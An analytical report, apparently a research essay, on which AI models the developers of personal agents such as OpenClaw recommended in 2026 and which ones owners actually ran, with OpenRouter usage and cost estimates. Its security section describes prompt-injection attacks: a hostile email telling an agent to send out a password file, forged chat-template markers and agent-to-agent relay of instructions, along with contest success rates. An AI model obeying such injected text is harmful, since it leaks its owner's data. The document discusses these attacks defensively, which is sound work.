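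Llama 3 70B's scores on Epoch's page suggest that it was better suited to writing jokes about memes, which doesn't require advanced mathematics, than to harder reasoning. It scored 84% on WinoGrande, a test of everyday language understanding, against 89% for the Anthropic model. On difficult competition mathematics, it scored 23%, against 37% for Anthropic's model and 47% for OpenAI's.

Cost was probably a smaller consideration. At GPT-4's 2023 prices, one call with a 6,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer cost $0.21, so 20 posts a day would have cost about $4 a day. That was trivial for a project with a $50,000 grant. It would have added up for someone running hundreds of accounts or answering every mention, but those owners could run a model at home. Willison reports running a 70-billion-parameter model on an Apple computer with 64 GB of memory.

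### After the boom

In January 2025 Fartcoin, another memecoin inspired by Truth Terminal's posts, reached a total value of $2.4 billion. That month Ayrey set up a foundation through which the bot can enter into contracts with the help of human custodians. He also founded a research lab, Upward Spiral, which aims to give models better values by training them on stories about cooperation and care for the planet. People there hold long conversations with Truth Terminal, and Ayrey says it has become sweeter and keeps offering him its money.

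ElizaOS has moved towards closed models. Its 2026 documentation gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an example of a main model, with GPT-5 as the first fallback and an open-weight OpenAI model as the second. Its hosted service uses GPT-5-mini for small tasks by default. These are only examples and defaults, but the early versions used a Llama model instead.

Agents that control money no longer belong only to crypto enthusiasts. Wu (2026) writes in *Where AI meets blockchain* that software now carries out financial transactions without human involvement, and that regulators are still catching up. *Crypto's final use case*, from the trade newsletter Blockworks, reports that many of the computers OpenClaw agents control hold the private keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Anyone with such a key can spend the wallet's contents, which Truth Terminal could never do without Ayrey.

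## Which models did the makers of open-source assistants recommend?

When OpenClaw became popular in January 2026, its developers recommended Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the best closed models. One of their two reasons was security, because an agent that reads hostile text needs a model that won't obey it. They later stopped naming a model and told users to pick the strongest one they could get. The software didn't enforce this advice, but anyone who followed it gave the most powerful agents the most capable models, which is the opposite of the assumption behind the argument about reckless individuals.

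### From Warelay to OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw in November 2025 as Warelay, a command-line program that relayed WhatsApp messages. In *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, Willison (2026) traced its later names through the code repository's README: CLAWDIS on 3 December, Clawdbot in early January, Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 30 January. Platformer's *Falling in and out of love with Moltbot* reports that Anthropic asked for the change from Clawdbot because the program closely resembled Anthropic's Claude Code.

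Around the time of the last renaming, the project had over 114,000 stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like. By 15 February it had 196,000 stars and 10,000 commits (recorded changes to the code) from 600 contributors. That day Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and planned to hand OpenClaw to an independent foundation. By late August OpenClaw's README named a non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, as the developer and listed OpenAI and NVIDIA among the sponsors.

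### How the advice changed

Copies and forks of the repository preserve older versions of the README and documentation. Some are undated, but their names and commit counts narrow down the date.

| Date (2026) | Document | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| 6 January | Model guide | Opus 4.5 for personal assistance |
| 8 January | Model guide | Opus 4.5, with Sonnet 4.5 as fallback |
| 10–27 January | README | A Claude Pro or Max plan with Opus 4.5 |
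| After 15 February | README | The same plans with Opus 4.6 |
| 3 March | Security guide | The strongest latest-generation model for any agent with tools |
| 22 March or later | README | The strongest latest-generation model available |
| May | FAQ | The best affordable model for high-stakes work, a cheaper one for routine chat |
| Late August | README | No advice on models |

On 6 January the developers added a paragraph to Clawdbot's *docs* claiming that for personal assistant work "nothing comes close to Opus". They said they had concluded this from testing, but gave no results. They suggested the $200 Claude Max subscription to anyone committing fully to Claude. Two days later, Clawdbot's *Models CLI plan* (2026) listed Opus 4.5 first but did not repeat the claim.

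The same guide summarised user reports, which it calls anecdotal, from a single Discord thread on 4 and 5 January. Users rated Opus best but complained about its cost and usage limits. For secondary jobs, they used two Chinese model families with open weights. GLM worked well on tasks that another model delegated to it, and MiniMax M2.1 was good enough for simple work, earning the nickname "Temu-Sonnet" after the discount shopping site. Among other closed models, users found GPT-5.2-Codex rough in conversation, and those who tried Grok abandoned it.

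The January version of Clawdbot's README, presumably in Steinberger's own words, reads "I strongly recommend Anthropic Pro/Max (100/200) + Opus 4.5". It cites the model's strength with long context and its better resistance to prompt injection.

Long context matters because Clawdbot's harness summarises older parts of the conversation to stay under the model's limit, according to its *FAQ* (2026). A summary can leave out an instruction such as "ask me before deleting anything", and the model then no longer has it. A model that handles long prompts well can work longer before this happens.

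The next version of the recommendation changed only the model number, to Opus 4.6. The copy of OpenClaw's README that contains it has 14,841 commits, so it probably dates from well after 15 February. By then Steinberger had announced his move to OpenAI, and the same page listed OpenAI as a sponsor. Commercial ties to OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, do not easily explain a recommendation of Anthropic's model.

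OpenClaw's README began recommending "the strongest latest-generation model available to you", without naming one, in late March at the earliest. It gives no reason for the change. Anthropic was limiting the use of its subscriptions in such agents that month, which would have made a Claude plan awkward to recommend. General wording also doesn't need updating when a new model comes out. The sample configuration further down the page still used Opus 4.6, so anyone who copied it got a Claude model.

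### Why a strong model counts as a security measure

In the owner's main conversation with an OpenClaw agent, tools run directly on the host computer unless the owner sets up a sandbox. By default, the agent sends unknown senders a pairing code and ignores their messages until the owner approves them, but strangers can still reach it through an email or web page that it reads.

Suppose an agent checks its owner's inbox overnight and finds an email with instructions to send the contents of a password file to some address. If the owner hasn't set up a sandbox or an approval step, the harness runs whatever tool call the model produces, so the file is safe only if the model recognises the trick.

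On 3 March, Steinberger (2026), in *docs*, made the security guide's warning stricter. The guide had told users to avoid older and weaker models for agents with tools or untrusted inboxes. It now told them not to use such models at all, because the risk was "too high".

A September version of OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* supports the advice with figures from a crowdsourced 2026 contest. Participants made 272,000 attacks on agents in 41 scenarios. An attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. The last two columns below extend those figures to the chance that at least one of n attacks succeeds, calculated as 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the success rate of one attack. This assumes that attacks are independent and equally likely to succeed.

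| Model | One attack | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 12% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% |

Choosing Opus over Gemini 2.5 Pro makes a big difference for an agent that occasionally receives a hostile email, but even Opus offers limited protection to an agent with a public address that attackers try repeatedly. OpenClaw's developers add that attackers who adapt to a defence have beaten the best published defences more than 80% of the time.

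The contest's scoring probably understates the danger to an incautious owner. It didn't count attacks that the agent made no effort to hide, since an attentive user could notice them, but an owner who never looks would miss those too.

All four models in this comparison are closed, so the figures don't show how vulnerable open-weight models are. The weakest was recently Google's flagship, so an owner could choose a famous closed model and still get a much more vulnerable agent. The warning is about smaller, older and cheaper models. Many open-weight models people run at home fit that description, but the largest open-weight models may not.

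A further weakness of models on the owner's own computer is the software that serves them. A model receives its prompt as one long text in which special markers separate the owner's words from its own earlier output. Some self-hosted servers treat a marker typed into an ordinary web page as a real one, so an attacker can forge a message that appears to come from the system or the model itself. OpenClaw strips the common markers from outside content before it reaches the model. OpenClaw's developers say that OpenAI and Anthropic do their own filtering.

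The developers call the choice of model the "first and cheapest layer" of defence, but they still want hard limits behind it, such as sandboxing and approval for risky commands. They advise anyone who has to use a small model to give the agent read-only tools, sandbox every session and switch off web access. A small model is usually fine for a chat-only agent with no tools.

They also suggest having a separate agent without tools read untrusted mail and pass a summary to the main agent. The owner has to configure this carefully because OpenClaw lets all agents on a machine message each other by default. A malicious email could therefore cause the mail-reading agent to send instructions to the main agent, which has tools.

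### What a new user actually gets

On a fresh installation, OpenClaw's installer starts a setup wizard. According to a May version of the *CLI Onboarding Reference*, the starting model depends mostly on which account the user connects. Logging in with an OpenAI subscription selects GPT-5.3-Codex unless the user has already chosen another company's model. An OpenAI API key selects the older GPT-5.1-Codex. The wizard writes the configuration automatically for MiniMax and Kimi, another Chinese family with open weights. The user can then choose a different model from a list or type in a name.

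The wizard warns if the model is unknown or the credentials are missing, but the reference describes no warning about a model that is too weak for an agent with tools. A user with a ChatGPT account therefore ends up with a closed model, and a user with a MiniMax key ends up with an open-weight one, whether or not they have read the security guide. This first choice tends to last, because OpenClaw keeps the existing main model when the owner connects another provider.

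By May, the wizard limited new local installations to a set of tools called "messaging" unless the owner had chosen another set. This default protects people who never read the documentation, but anyone who wants a more powerful agent can change it.

In the May FAQ, OpenClaw's built-in short names for switching models, such as `opus`, `gpt` and `gemini`, all refer to closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. To use an open-weight model, the owner has to type its full name or create a short one.

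One OpenClaw command makes it easy to go against the advice. It scans OpenRouter for free models and, if the owner asks, makes the top result the agent's main model. It ranks the models by whether they accept images, how quickly they call tools, how much text they can handle and how many parameters they have, but not by how well they resist prompt injection.

The May FAQ also gave more weight to cost. It recommended the best model the owner could afford for high-stakes work and a cheaper one for "routine chat or summaries". One of its sample configurations used MiniMax M2.7 by default and switched to GPT-5.5 on request. Dividing the work this way saves money but fits the security argument poorly, because summarising web pages and emails exposes the cheaper model to text from strangers. The developers' own security guide explains that a cheap model is reasonable for this work only if it can't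 use powerful tools.

The recommendation probably most influenced people who read the README in January and February, when it named a specific model and plan. Those early users were also the most likely to follow technical instructions. The recommendation probably had less effect on people who connected whatever account they already had. Incautious owners may also be the least likely to read a security guide, though they could still have chosen Opus because it worked better.

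### Advice from companies that sell or host open models

Other companies soon published instructions for running the same harness on open-weight models. Docker, which makes software for packaging programs, published its instructions while the project was still called Clawdbot. They described how to replace outside services with models on the owner's machine. Docker's suggestions included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss for complex reasoning and scheduling.

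In *Liberate your OpenClaw* (27 March 2026), Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, told Claude users affected by Anthropic's limits to move their agents to open models. It described a hosted model as the fastest way back to a capable agent and recommended a local one for privacy and full control.

NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* recommends Qwen3.6 27B, which has 27 billion parameters, for graphics cards with at least 24 GB of memory. For cards with 12 to 16 GB, it suggests models with 9 or 12 billion parameters. It also advises a context window of at least 32,000 tokens, and preferably 64,000 or more, so that long agent sessions fit.

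OpenClaw's developers warn about these kinds of model. A 27-billion-parameter model takes up 54 GB at the usual 16 bits per parameter and 27 GB at 8 bits. To fit it on a 24 GB card, the owner has to quantize it, storing each parameter in fewer than 8 bits. The May FAQ includes a "strong warning" that weaker or over-quantized models are more vulnerable to prompt injection and unsafe behaviour, but it doesn't define how much quantization is too much.

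NVIDIA sells the hardware that local models need, and Hugging Face offers access to hosted models, so neither is a neutral adviser. Still, NVIDIA doesn't recommend only open models. Its *Which Models Are Best for Long‑Running Agents or Claws?* (2026) describes NemoClaw, a package that installs OpenClaw with both NVIDIA's open Nemotron models and closed frontier models, and suggests running the open ones locally for sensitive work. This keeps private data away from other companies, but it doesn't stop a hostile email from misleading the model.

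By spring 2026, a new user could find both an official warning against small models and a sponsor's instructions for installing one. It had become easy to run the harness on open-weight models, but these guides include no measurements of whether those models were safe enough for an agent with full access to a computer.

### Hermes Agent and tools that operate a computer

Hermes Agent, a harness from Nous Research, competes with OpenClaw for users. The documentation index in OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) lists a comparison with Hermes Agent and a guide to migrating from it.

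The Hermes Agent harness works with models from many companies, including closed models, although it shares its name with Nous Research's open-weight Hermes models. We have not checked which model its setup preselects.

Several other open-source tools let a model operate a browser or a whole computer. Their default models change often, and we have not traced them version by version as we did OpenClaw's, so we give only a rough picture of their earlier versions.

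- Open Interpreter, which runs code on the user's machine, started with GPT-4 as its default and later moved to GPT-4o. It asked for approval before running code, but users could turn this off.
- Goose, from the payments company Block, worked with many models. Its developers recommended Claude in 2025 because the tool relies heavily on tool calls.
- browser-use, which controls a web browser, used GPT-4o in its early examples.
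- UI-TARS Desktop, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, was built around ByteDance's own UI-TARS models, some of which have open weights.

The first three could also use local models, but their developers favored closed ones in their examples and advice. UI-TARS Desktop is the exception, probably because ByteDance trained its models specifically to read screens and decide where to click. A small model can do well at a narrow task it was trained for. But learning to find the right button doesn't teach it to ignore a hostile instruction on the page, so the security argument for a stronger model still applies.

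## Which models do users of these assistants actually run?

By November 2026, OpenClaw agents that got their models through OpenRouter ran mostly on cheap models from Chinese companies, most of which had downloadable weights. OpenRouter carries only part of OpenClaw traffic, so its figures alone don't show what most owners run.

### OpenClaw in November 2026

A 23 November copy of OpenRouter's page for OpenClaw lists the ten models that processed the most tokens. None comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Step 5 Preview, from the Chinese company StepFun, processed more tokens than the other nine combined.

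| Model | Developer | Tokens (trillions) | Share of total | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 5 Preview | StepFun | 6.72 | 48% | Open since 15 October |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | MiniMax | 1.16 | 8% | Open |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | DeepSeek | 1.09 | 8% | Probably open |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 1.04 | 7% | Probably open |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Z.ai | 0.67 | 5% | Probably open |
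| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA | 0.30 | 2% | Open |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, July version | DeepSeek | 0.30 | 2% | Probably open |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | 0.23 | 2% | Probably open |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, April version | DeepSeek | 0.22 | 2% | Open |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | 0.17 | 1% | Open, with conditions |
| 488 other models | Various | 2.1 | 15% | Mixed |

The page gives a total of 14 trillion tokens without stating the period, but it must be about 30 days. Earlier copies of OpenClaw's page are labelled "Last 30 days", and their total fell from 6.95 trillion in May to 4.65 trillion on 2 September, whereas a running total since January could not fall. OpenRouter also listed 488 billion tokens for OpenClaw on 24 November, apparently for one day, and thirty days at that rate would come to 14.6 trillion.

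### Which of these models are open-weight?

A low price or a Chinese developer doesn't make a model open-weight, and a closed model can become open-weight soon after release, as Step 5 Preview did. LLM Reference's *Step Models by StepFun* dates the model to September 2026. IT之家's *阶跃 Step 5 Preview 大模型权重开放，支持 100 万 token 上下文窗口* reports that StepFun released the weights on 15 October, when the model was already second on OpenRouter's daily and weekly rankings. For an agent that used it throughout October, the model therefore went from closed to open-weight mid-month, with no change in the agent's behaviour or bill.

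The next version may reverse this. iXBT's *StepFun выпустила ИИ-модель Step 5 с 600 млрд параметров* (2026) reports that StepFun launched Step 5 in December with closed weights and promised to publish them later. If every OpenClaw owner who uses the preview moved to Step 5 before the weights were published, open-weight models' share of OpenClaw's tokens would fall by 48 percentage points, even though nobody had switched to an American model.

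The evidence that the MiniMax and NVIDIA models are open is fairly direct. OpenRouter describes M3.1 Flash as open-weight and Nemotron 3 Ultra as open. The weights of MiniMax M3 have been on Hugging Face since June, but sources disagree about the licence. NVIDIA's *minimaxai / minimax-m3* (2026) describes it as non-commercial. Systems-analysis.ru describes a community licence that allows commercial use with attribution and notification, and requires permission for products earning over $20 million a year. Either licence would let a hobbyist run the model at home.

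It is less clear whether the newest models from DeepSeek and Z.ai are open-weight, because OpenRouter's descriptions of them mention no licence. In July, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) described both companies' leading models as open-weight, but those were earlier versions, evidently the April version of V4 Flash in DeepSeek's case. The newer models are probably open-weight too.

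Open-weight models processed about 61% of OpenClaw's tokens on OpenRouter, counting only models with reasonably clear evidence that they are open-weight. Including models that are probably open-weight raises the share to 85%, and some of the remaining 488 models must be open-weight too.

A closed product can also contain an open-weight model. In March 2026, the coding tool Cursor launched a model called Composer 2. Within a day, a developer found in its traffic an identifier for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed the connection (一色, 2026, *あなたが使うAIの「中身」、実は中国モデルかも 米企業のAPI利用で58％*). If a personal agent had used Composer 2, a count by product name would have classified it as closed.

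### Hermes Agent

Hermes Agent processes about four times as many tokens on OpenRouter as OpenClaw. A copy of its OpenRouter page from 18 November shows 56.8 trillion tokens, again for about a month.

| Model | Tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | 12.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 9.17 |
| Solar Mini 4 (Upstage) | 3.91 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 3.46 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 3.27 |
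| Step 5 Preview | 3.01 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 1.75 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, July version | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 1.32 |

The two closed American models on this list are GPT-6 Luna, the small, cheap member of OpenAI's GPT-6 series, and Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's flagship. Together they processed 5% of Hermes Agent's tokens. The status of Solar Mini 4, from the Korean company Upstage, is unconfirmed.

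Step 5 Preview accounts for 48% of OpenClaw's tokens but 5% of Hermes Agent's. Users of the two harnesses want similar things from a model, so the gap is unlikely to reflect quality alone. A promotion, a default setting or a few very busy agents could each explain it, but OpenRouter doesn't publish the data needed to distinguish between these causes.

### When closed models lost their places

Before OpenClaw became popular, closed models processed most of OpenRouter's traffic. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, analyzed over 100 trillion tokens that passed through the service. Most of the analysis covers November 2024 to November 2025. The researchers saw only metadata, such as the model's name and the number of tokens, and counted a model as open if its weights were publicly available. Open models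 grew to about a third of all tokens by late 2025. The weekly share of Chinese open models rose from as little as 1.2% to nearly 30% in some weeks.

Aubakirova and colleagues described an equilibrium in which open-weight models held a share of roughly 30%. That balance no longer held by the following summer. In the last week of June 2026, Chinese models had 48% of OpenRouter's traffic and American models had 32%, down from 74% a year earlier, according to CNBC figures cited by 一色. Some of those Chinese models were closed, so the 48% is not an open-weight share.

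These totals cover all traffic through OpenRouter, including coding tools and role-play apps. Dated copies and news reports give a rougher series of figures for OpenClaw alone.

| Date (2026) | Most used model in OpenClaw | Best-placed model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Kimi K2.5 | Not given |
| 5 March | Step 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6, fifth |
| 6 May | GLM 5 Turbo | Claude Sonnet 4.6, third |
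| 5 November | Step 5 Preview | GPT-6 Luna, eleventh |
| 23 November | Step 5 Preview | None in the top ten |

The February entry comes from Periodista Digital's *OpenClaw anuncia acceso gratuito a Kimi K2.5* (2026), which reads like a press release and also announces free access to Kimi K2.5 for OpenClaw users. The March ranking, in etnet's *【ＡＩ】階躍星辰Step 3.5 Flash全面開源，衝上OpenClaw榜首* (2026), appeared the day after StepFun fully opened Step 3.5 Flash, which ranked first. MiniMax M2.5 was second, a free preview of Trinity Large from the American company Arcee AI was third, and Kimi K2.5 was fourth.

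A Chinese model already ranked first on OpenRouter in February, while the project's README was recommending Claude Opus. Both can be true because an owner who followed the README and used a Claude subscription would have sent nothing through OpenRouter.

Closed models were still common on OpenRouter in February. On 7 February, seven of the top ten models in its *AI Model Rankings* (2026) were closed. By 22 February, five were, and MiniMax M2.5 had more than twice the tokens of any other model on the list. OpenClaw was the largest application on both dates, and its daily use doubled from 140 billion tokens to 291 billion.

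The May data are the most informative in the series because a full list of 20 models survives, with prices. In OpenRouter's *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw* (2026), four Claude and three Gemini models processed 35% of the top 20's tokens, and models with open weights processed about 43%. The remaining 22% went to an anonymous test model and three Chinese models, GLM 5 Turbo, Qwen3.6 Plus and MiMo-V2-Pro. OpenRouter doesn't describe these three as open, though it does describe some other models on the list that way. If all four were closed, closed models still processed a majority of the top 20's tokens in May. Counting every Chinese model as open would instead give open models the majority.

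In the OpenRouter copy of 5 November, five American closed models remained in the top 20, together accounting for 4% of its tokens. Their use had also fallen in absolute terms, from about 2.8 trillion tokens a month to 0.45 trillion, even though OpenClaw's total had grown. A second copy, which OpenRouter produced a day later, has the same five models in the same part of the list.

So the closed models lost their places in OpenClaw's top ten between 6 May and 5 November. The September copies contain totals but no list of models, which leaves the month uncertain. July is a fair guess, since Axios found that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places across OpenRouter in the middle of that month. But in mid-September OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Luna, another small model, led OpenRouter's overall ranking.

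Some of the missing Claude traffic may have moved to Hermes Agent, which grew from 217 billion tokens a day in early May (opcldatabase, *May 2026 snapshot*, 2026) to 1.75 trillion in late November. Claude Opus 5.5 alone now processes nearly three times as many tokens for Hermes Agent as the five closed models in OpenClaw's top 20 process for OpenClaw combined. Other owners may have switched to a Claude subscription, which would look the same in OpenRouter's data as giving up on Claude.

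### Tokens and money

OpenClaw users spent an estimated $3.5 million on Claude Opus 4.6 through OpenRouter and $0.3 million on MiniMax M2.7, although MiniMax processed about 50% more tokens (859 billion, compared with 560 billion). OpenRouter doesn't publish OpenClaw spending by model, so these estimates combine its token counts with list prices. In May, Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, while M2.7 cost $0.30 and $1.20. The estimates also assume that 93.4% of tokens were input. Claw Times cites an analysis that found this share in OpenRouter's programming category, and it is plausible for any agent that resends its history at every step. At that ratio, a million tokens of Opus 4.6 cost 0.934 × $5 + 0.066 × $25 = $6.32.

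The table repeats this for every listed model with a known price. "American closed" means models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google without released weights.

| Harness and month | American closed: share of tokens | American closed: share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, May (top 20) | 35% | 80% |
| OpenClaw, November (top 20) | 4% | 7% to 13% |
| Hermes Agent, November (nine of the top ten) | 8% | 42% to 59% |

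The ranges arise because OpenRouter's November page lists Claude models at a "batch" price, which is half the normal rate. The lower figure assumes owners paid the batch price, and the higher figure assumes they paid the normal rate. The Hermes row uses prices from OpenClaw's page, treats Nemotron 3 Ultra as free and omits Solar Mini 4, which has no price there. No row accounts for providers' discounts on cached input, so the shares are more reliable than the dollar amounts.

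In May, then, owners gave American models a third of the work and four fifths of their spending. Roughly the same pattern still holds for Hermes Agent in November, where Claude Opus 5.5 processes 2% of the tokens but probably accounts for the largest or second-largest share of spending. It no longer holds for OpenClaw, but only because of Step 5 Preview, which is expensive for a Chinese model at $1 per million input tokens. Excluding that model, American closed models would account for about half of OpenClaw spending, or more at normal Claude prices. If StepFun gave away many of the Step 5 Preview tokens, their true share is closer to half than to 7%.

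An independent estimate from April is consistent with this. CodeSOTA's *Which models do AI agents actually use?* combined OpenRouter data for 30 applications, many of them coding tools. Anthropic's models accounted for 17% of the tokens and 62% of an estimated $74.6 million in monthly spending.

CodeSOTA's figures are not always reliable, though. CodeSOTA's *ZeroClaw* (2026), which covers a small harness of the same type, gives a monthly total of 4.2 billion tokens, but the models listed below it add up to 22.8 billion. In August the site's OpenClaw page gave 139.8 billion tokens for 30 days. That is about one thirtieth of OpenRouter's own total a week later, so it was almost certainly one day's traffic, mislabeled. Shares of spending would still be correct if this error affected every application equally, but it didn't, because the site's monthly figure for Hermes Agent on the same date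 was correct.

Across OpenRouter as a whole, cheap models have made token volume an even less reliable measure of spending. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) estimates that token volume nearly tripled between March and June while OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60%. These estimates imply that revenue rose by only about a fifth.

### What OpenRouter's figures leave out

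OpenRouter's rankings include only applications that opt in, and exclude requests that a user or an application keeps private. They also omit subscription logins, models run at home and, as OpenRouter warns, use through a model developer's own API. The API omission excludes both owners who use an Anthropic key in OpenClaw and those who have an account with DeepSeek or Moonshot, so it could bias the rankings in either direction.

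Token counts also give a few busy agents great weight. Step 5 Preview processed about 224 billion tokens a day for OpenClaw in November. Two thousand agents using 100 million tokens a day each would account for nearly all of that, and an agent could use 100 million tokens in about 60 runs of 50 tool calls each. CodeSOTA's *Hermes Agent* (2026) reports 41.3 trillion tokens and 422 million requests for a month in the summer, or about 98,000 tokens per request, so most of the tokens OpenRouter counts are old conversation that the harness sends again.

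Free models inflate the counts further, because owners have no reason to limit their use. In May, free versions of Nemotron 3 Super, MiniMax M2.5 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b processed 17% of the tokens in OpenClaw's top 20. In early November, versions marked free processed only 3%. Free use therefore helps explain the spring figures but not the autumn ones, unless Step 5 Preview was on a promotion that the price list doesn't show. NVIDIA offered that model free on its own site, where NVIDIA's *Stepfun ai* (2026) counts 22 million calls in 30 days, but those calls are separate from OpenRouter's.

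The effect of the omissions depends on the fraction, s, of the agents' traffic that OpenRouter carries. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of tokens on OpenRouter and 10% of tokens elsewhere go to open-weight models. The overall open-weight share is then 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s).

| OpenRouter's part of all agent traffic | Open-weight share if 10% elsewhere is open | Open-weight share if 40% elsewhere is open |
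|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 65% |
| 80% | 74% | 80% |

OpenRouter's figures don't show which of these cases is correct. In the middle column, open-weight models get most of the tokens only once OpenRouter handles more than half of the total. The last column raises open-weight models' share of tokens outside OpenRouter to 40%, which could be realistic if many owners run local models or live in China. In that column, open-weight models get at least half of all tokens in every row.

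Nobody has published a good estimate of s for personal agents. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) puts OpenRouter at 1–2% of the world's language-model tokens but gives no method. That total would include things like Google's AI summaries in search, so the figure is of little use here. OpenRouter caters to hobbyists who want to try many models, so its share of their traffic is surely larger than 2%. Aubakirova and colleagues call the service a "representative lens" on how people use language models, but this overstates how well it represents agents whose developers were telling people to buy a Claude subscription.

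### Chinese users

The largest group of users missing from OpenRouter's data may be in China, where OpenClaw spread quickly in early 2026. China Innovation Watch's *OpenClaw’s China frenzy* (2026) reports that Tencent engineers installed the software for nearly 1,000 people who queued outside the company's Shenzhen headquarters. Within weeks, five large cloud companies offered one-click installation. By early March, over 100,000 people were running OpenClaw on small servers rented from Tencent Cloud, and sellers on the shopping site Taobao charged 100 to 500 yuan to set it up remotely.

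Most of these people probably use Chinese models. OpenAI and Anthropic don't officially serve mainland China, and Alibaba's cloud business created a model subscription specifically for OpenClaw users. It's less certain that those models are open-weight, since Alibaba and other Chinese companies keep some of theirs closed. China Innovation Watch doesn't report which models the 100,000 Tencent customers chose. If half of them used an open-weight model, those 50,000 people would be mostly missing from OpenRouter's data.

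The newsletter also claims that Chinese models processed 61% of OpenRouter's tokens worldwide in late February, with OpenClaw driving the demand. This looks like a misreading, because in the copy of OpenRouter's ranking from 22 February, Chinese models have 61% of the top ten models' tokens, not of all tokens. That would explain why CNBC's figure four months later was only 48%, despite further growth.

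### Votes, scans and Moltbook

Other evidence about users' choices is thin. On 3 May, visitors voting for their favourite model on Price Per Token's *Best AI Models for OpenClaw* (2026) ranked Kimi K2.5 first, GLM 4.7 second and Claude Opus 4.6 third. The result fits a mixed population, but the winner's net score was only 59 votes, and people can vote for a model they don't run. Kimi K2.5 was fifteenth by use on OpenRouter's own list at the time.

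Researchers can also scan the internet for computers that accept connections from anyone. By March 2026, scans had found more than 40,000 exposed OpenClaw installations, and China's industry ministry had issued a security warning, according to China Innovation Watch. The count gives a minimum for the number of installations at the time and shows that many owners had configured them badly. It doesn't show which models they used, because that setting is in a configuration file that a scanner shouldn't read. Scans for Ollama, a program for running open-weight models at home, could list the models on a computer but not show whether an agent or a chat window was using them.

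Moltbook is a natural place to look because its members are agents that post in public, but Johnston and Incera (2026), in *Generative AI Digest*, don't break down its members by model, and Clark had no count either. A study would have to ask the owners or guess each agent's model from its writing style. Such guesses become unreliable when one model has learned from another's output, as Truth Terminal did from Claude's.

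None of these sources separates incautious owners from careful ones. OpenRouter's token counts don't show whether a person approves an agent's commands, and its ranking doesn't distinguish agents that move money from agents that summarise the news. The exposed installations are the closest evidence of incautious owners, because leaving a server open to strangers is careless, but someone who does so may still approve every payment by hand.

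## Why do users choose a closed or an open model?

Price explains most of these choices, but it depends on the type of account as well as the model. In early 2026, Claude subscribers could run an agent on Claude Opus for a flat fee, often for much less than the same tokens cost through the API. Anthropic ended this in April and partly restored it in June. In the meantime, owners could keep an always-on agent affordable with either a cheap open-weight model or an OpenAI subscription.

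### What an agent costs to run

Every call resends the conversation so far, along with text that the harness adds. According to OpenClaw's *Token use and costs*, the owner's workspace files alone can take up 60,000 characters of each prompt, or about 15,000 tokens.

Heartbeats repeat this day and night. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* gives a default interval of 30 minutes, or an hour for owners who log in with a Claude account. Each heartbeat is a full run, and in a long conversation it can carry about 100,000 tokens of history. At 48 heartbeats a day, that is 4.8 million tokens, which cost $19 at Claude Opus 5.5's uncached input price, even if nothing needs doing. An owner can cut each heartbeat to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens by starting it with an empty history, but this setting is off by default.

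Heartbeats aren't always the main expense. *I reduced my OpenClaw token usage by 10x* describes an owner who slowed them down but whose bill kept growing. The logs showed that the harness had never summarised the agent's old conversations, so every scheduled job and group-chat reply sent the growing transcript again. Fixing this and removing some duplicated work cut daily use from about 2.2 million tokens to 256,000.

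For example, an agent that runs 50 times a day, with 60,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens per run, would use about 3.1 million tokens a day, somewhat more than this owner used before the fixes. Over 30 days, it would use 90 million input tokens and 2.25 million output tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so the month would cost $360 + $45 = $405.

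Caching changes the total cost a lot. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for input that Opus 5.5 has recently processed, but $8 per million to store new input for an hour. The last column of the table assumes that 50,000 of each run's 60,000 input tokens are already cached and the other 10,000 are new.

| Model | Kind | Month without caching | Month with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | $405 | $180 |
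| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Closed | $203 | $90 |
| MiniMax M2.7, at its May price | Open-weight | $30 | About $9, if the host charges a tenth for cached input |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Closed | $10 | $5 |

Caching only helps if the next run comes before the cache expires. Fifty evenly spaced runs a day are 29 minutes apart, so Anthropic's cheaper five-minute cache would expire before each one. The owner would pay $5 per million tokens to store the whole prompt again each time, and the month would cost $495, more than without caching. An extra heartbeat can save money by keeping the cache from expiring, and OpenClaw's developers suggest one every 55 minutes for a one-hour cache. For a 60,000-token prompt on Opus 5.5, each heartbeat costs about one cent plus output, compared with 48 cents to store the prompt again.

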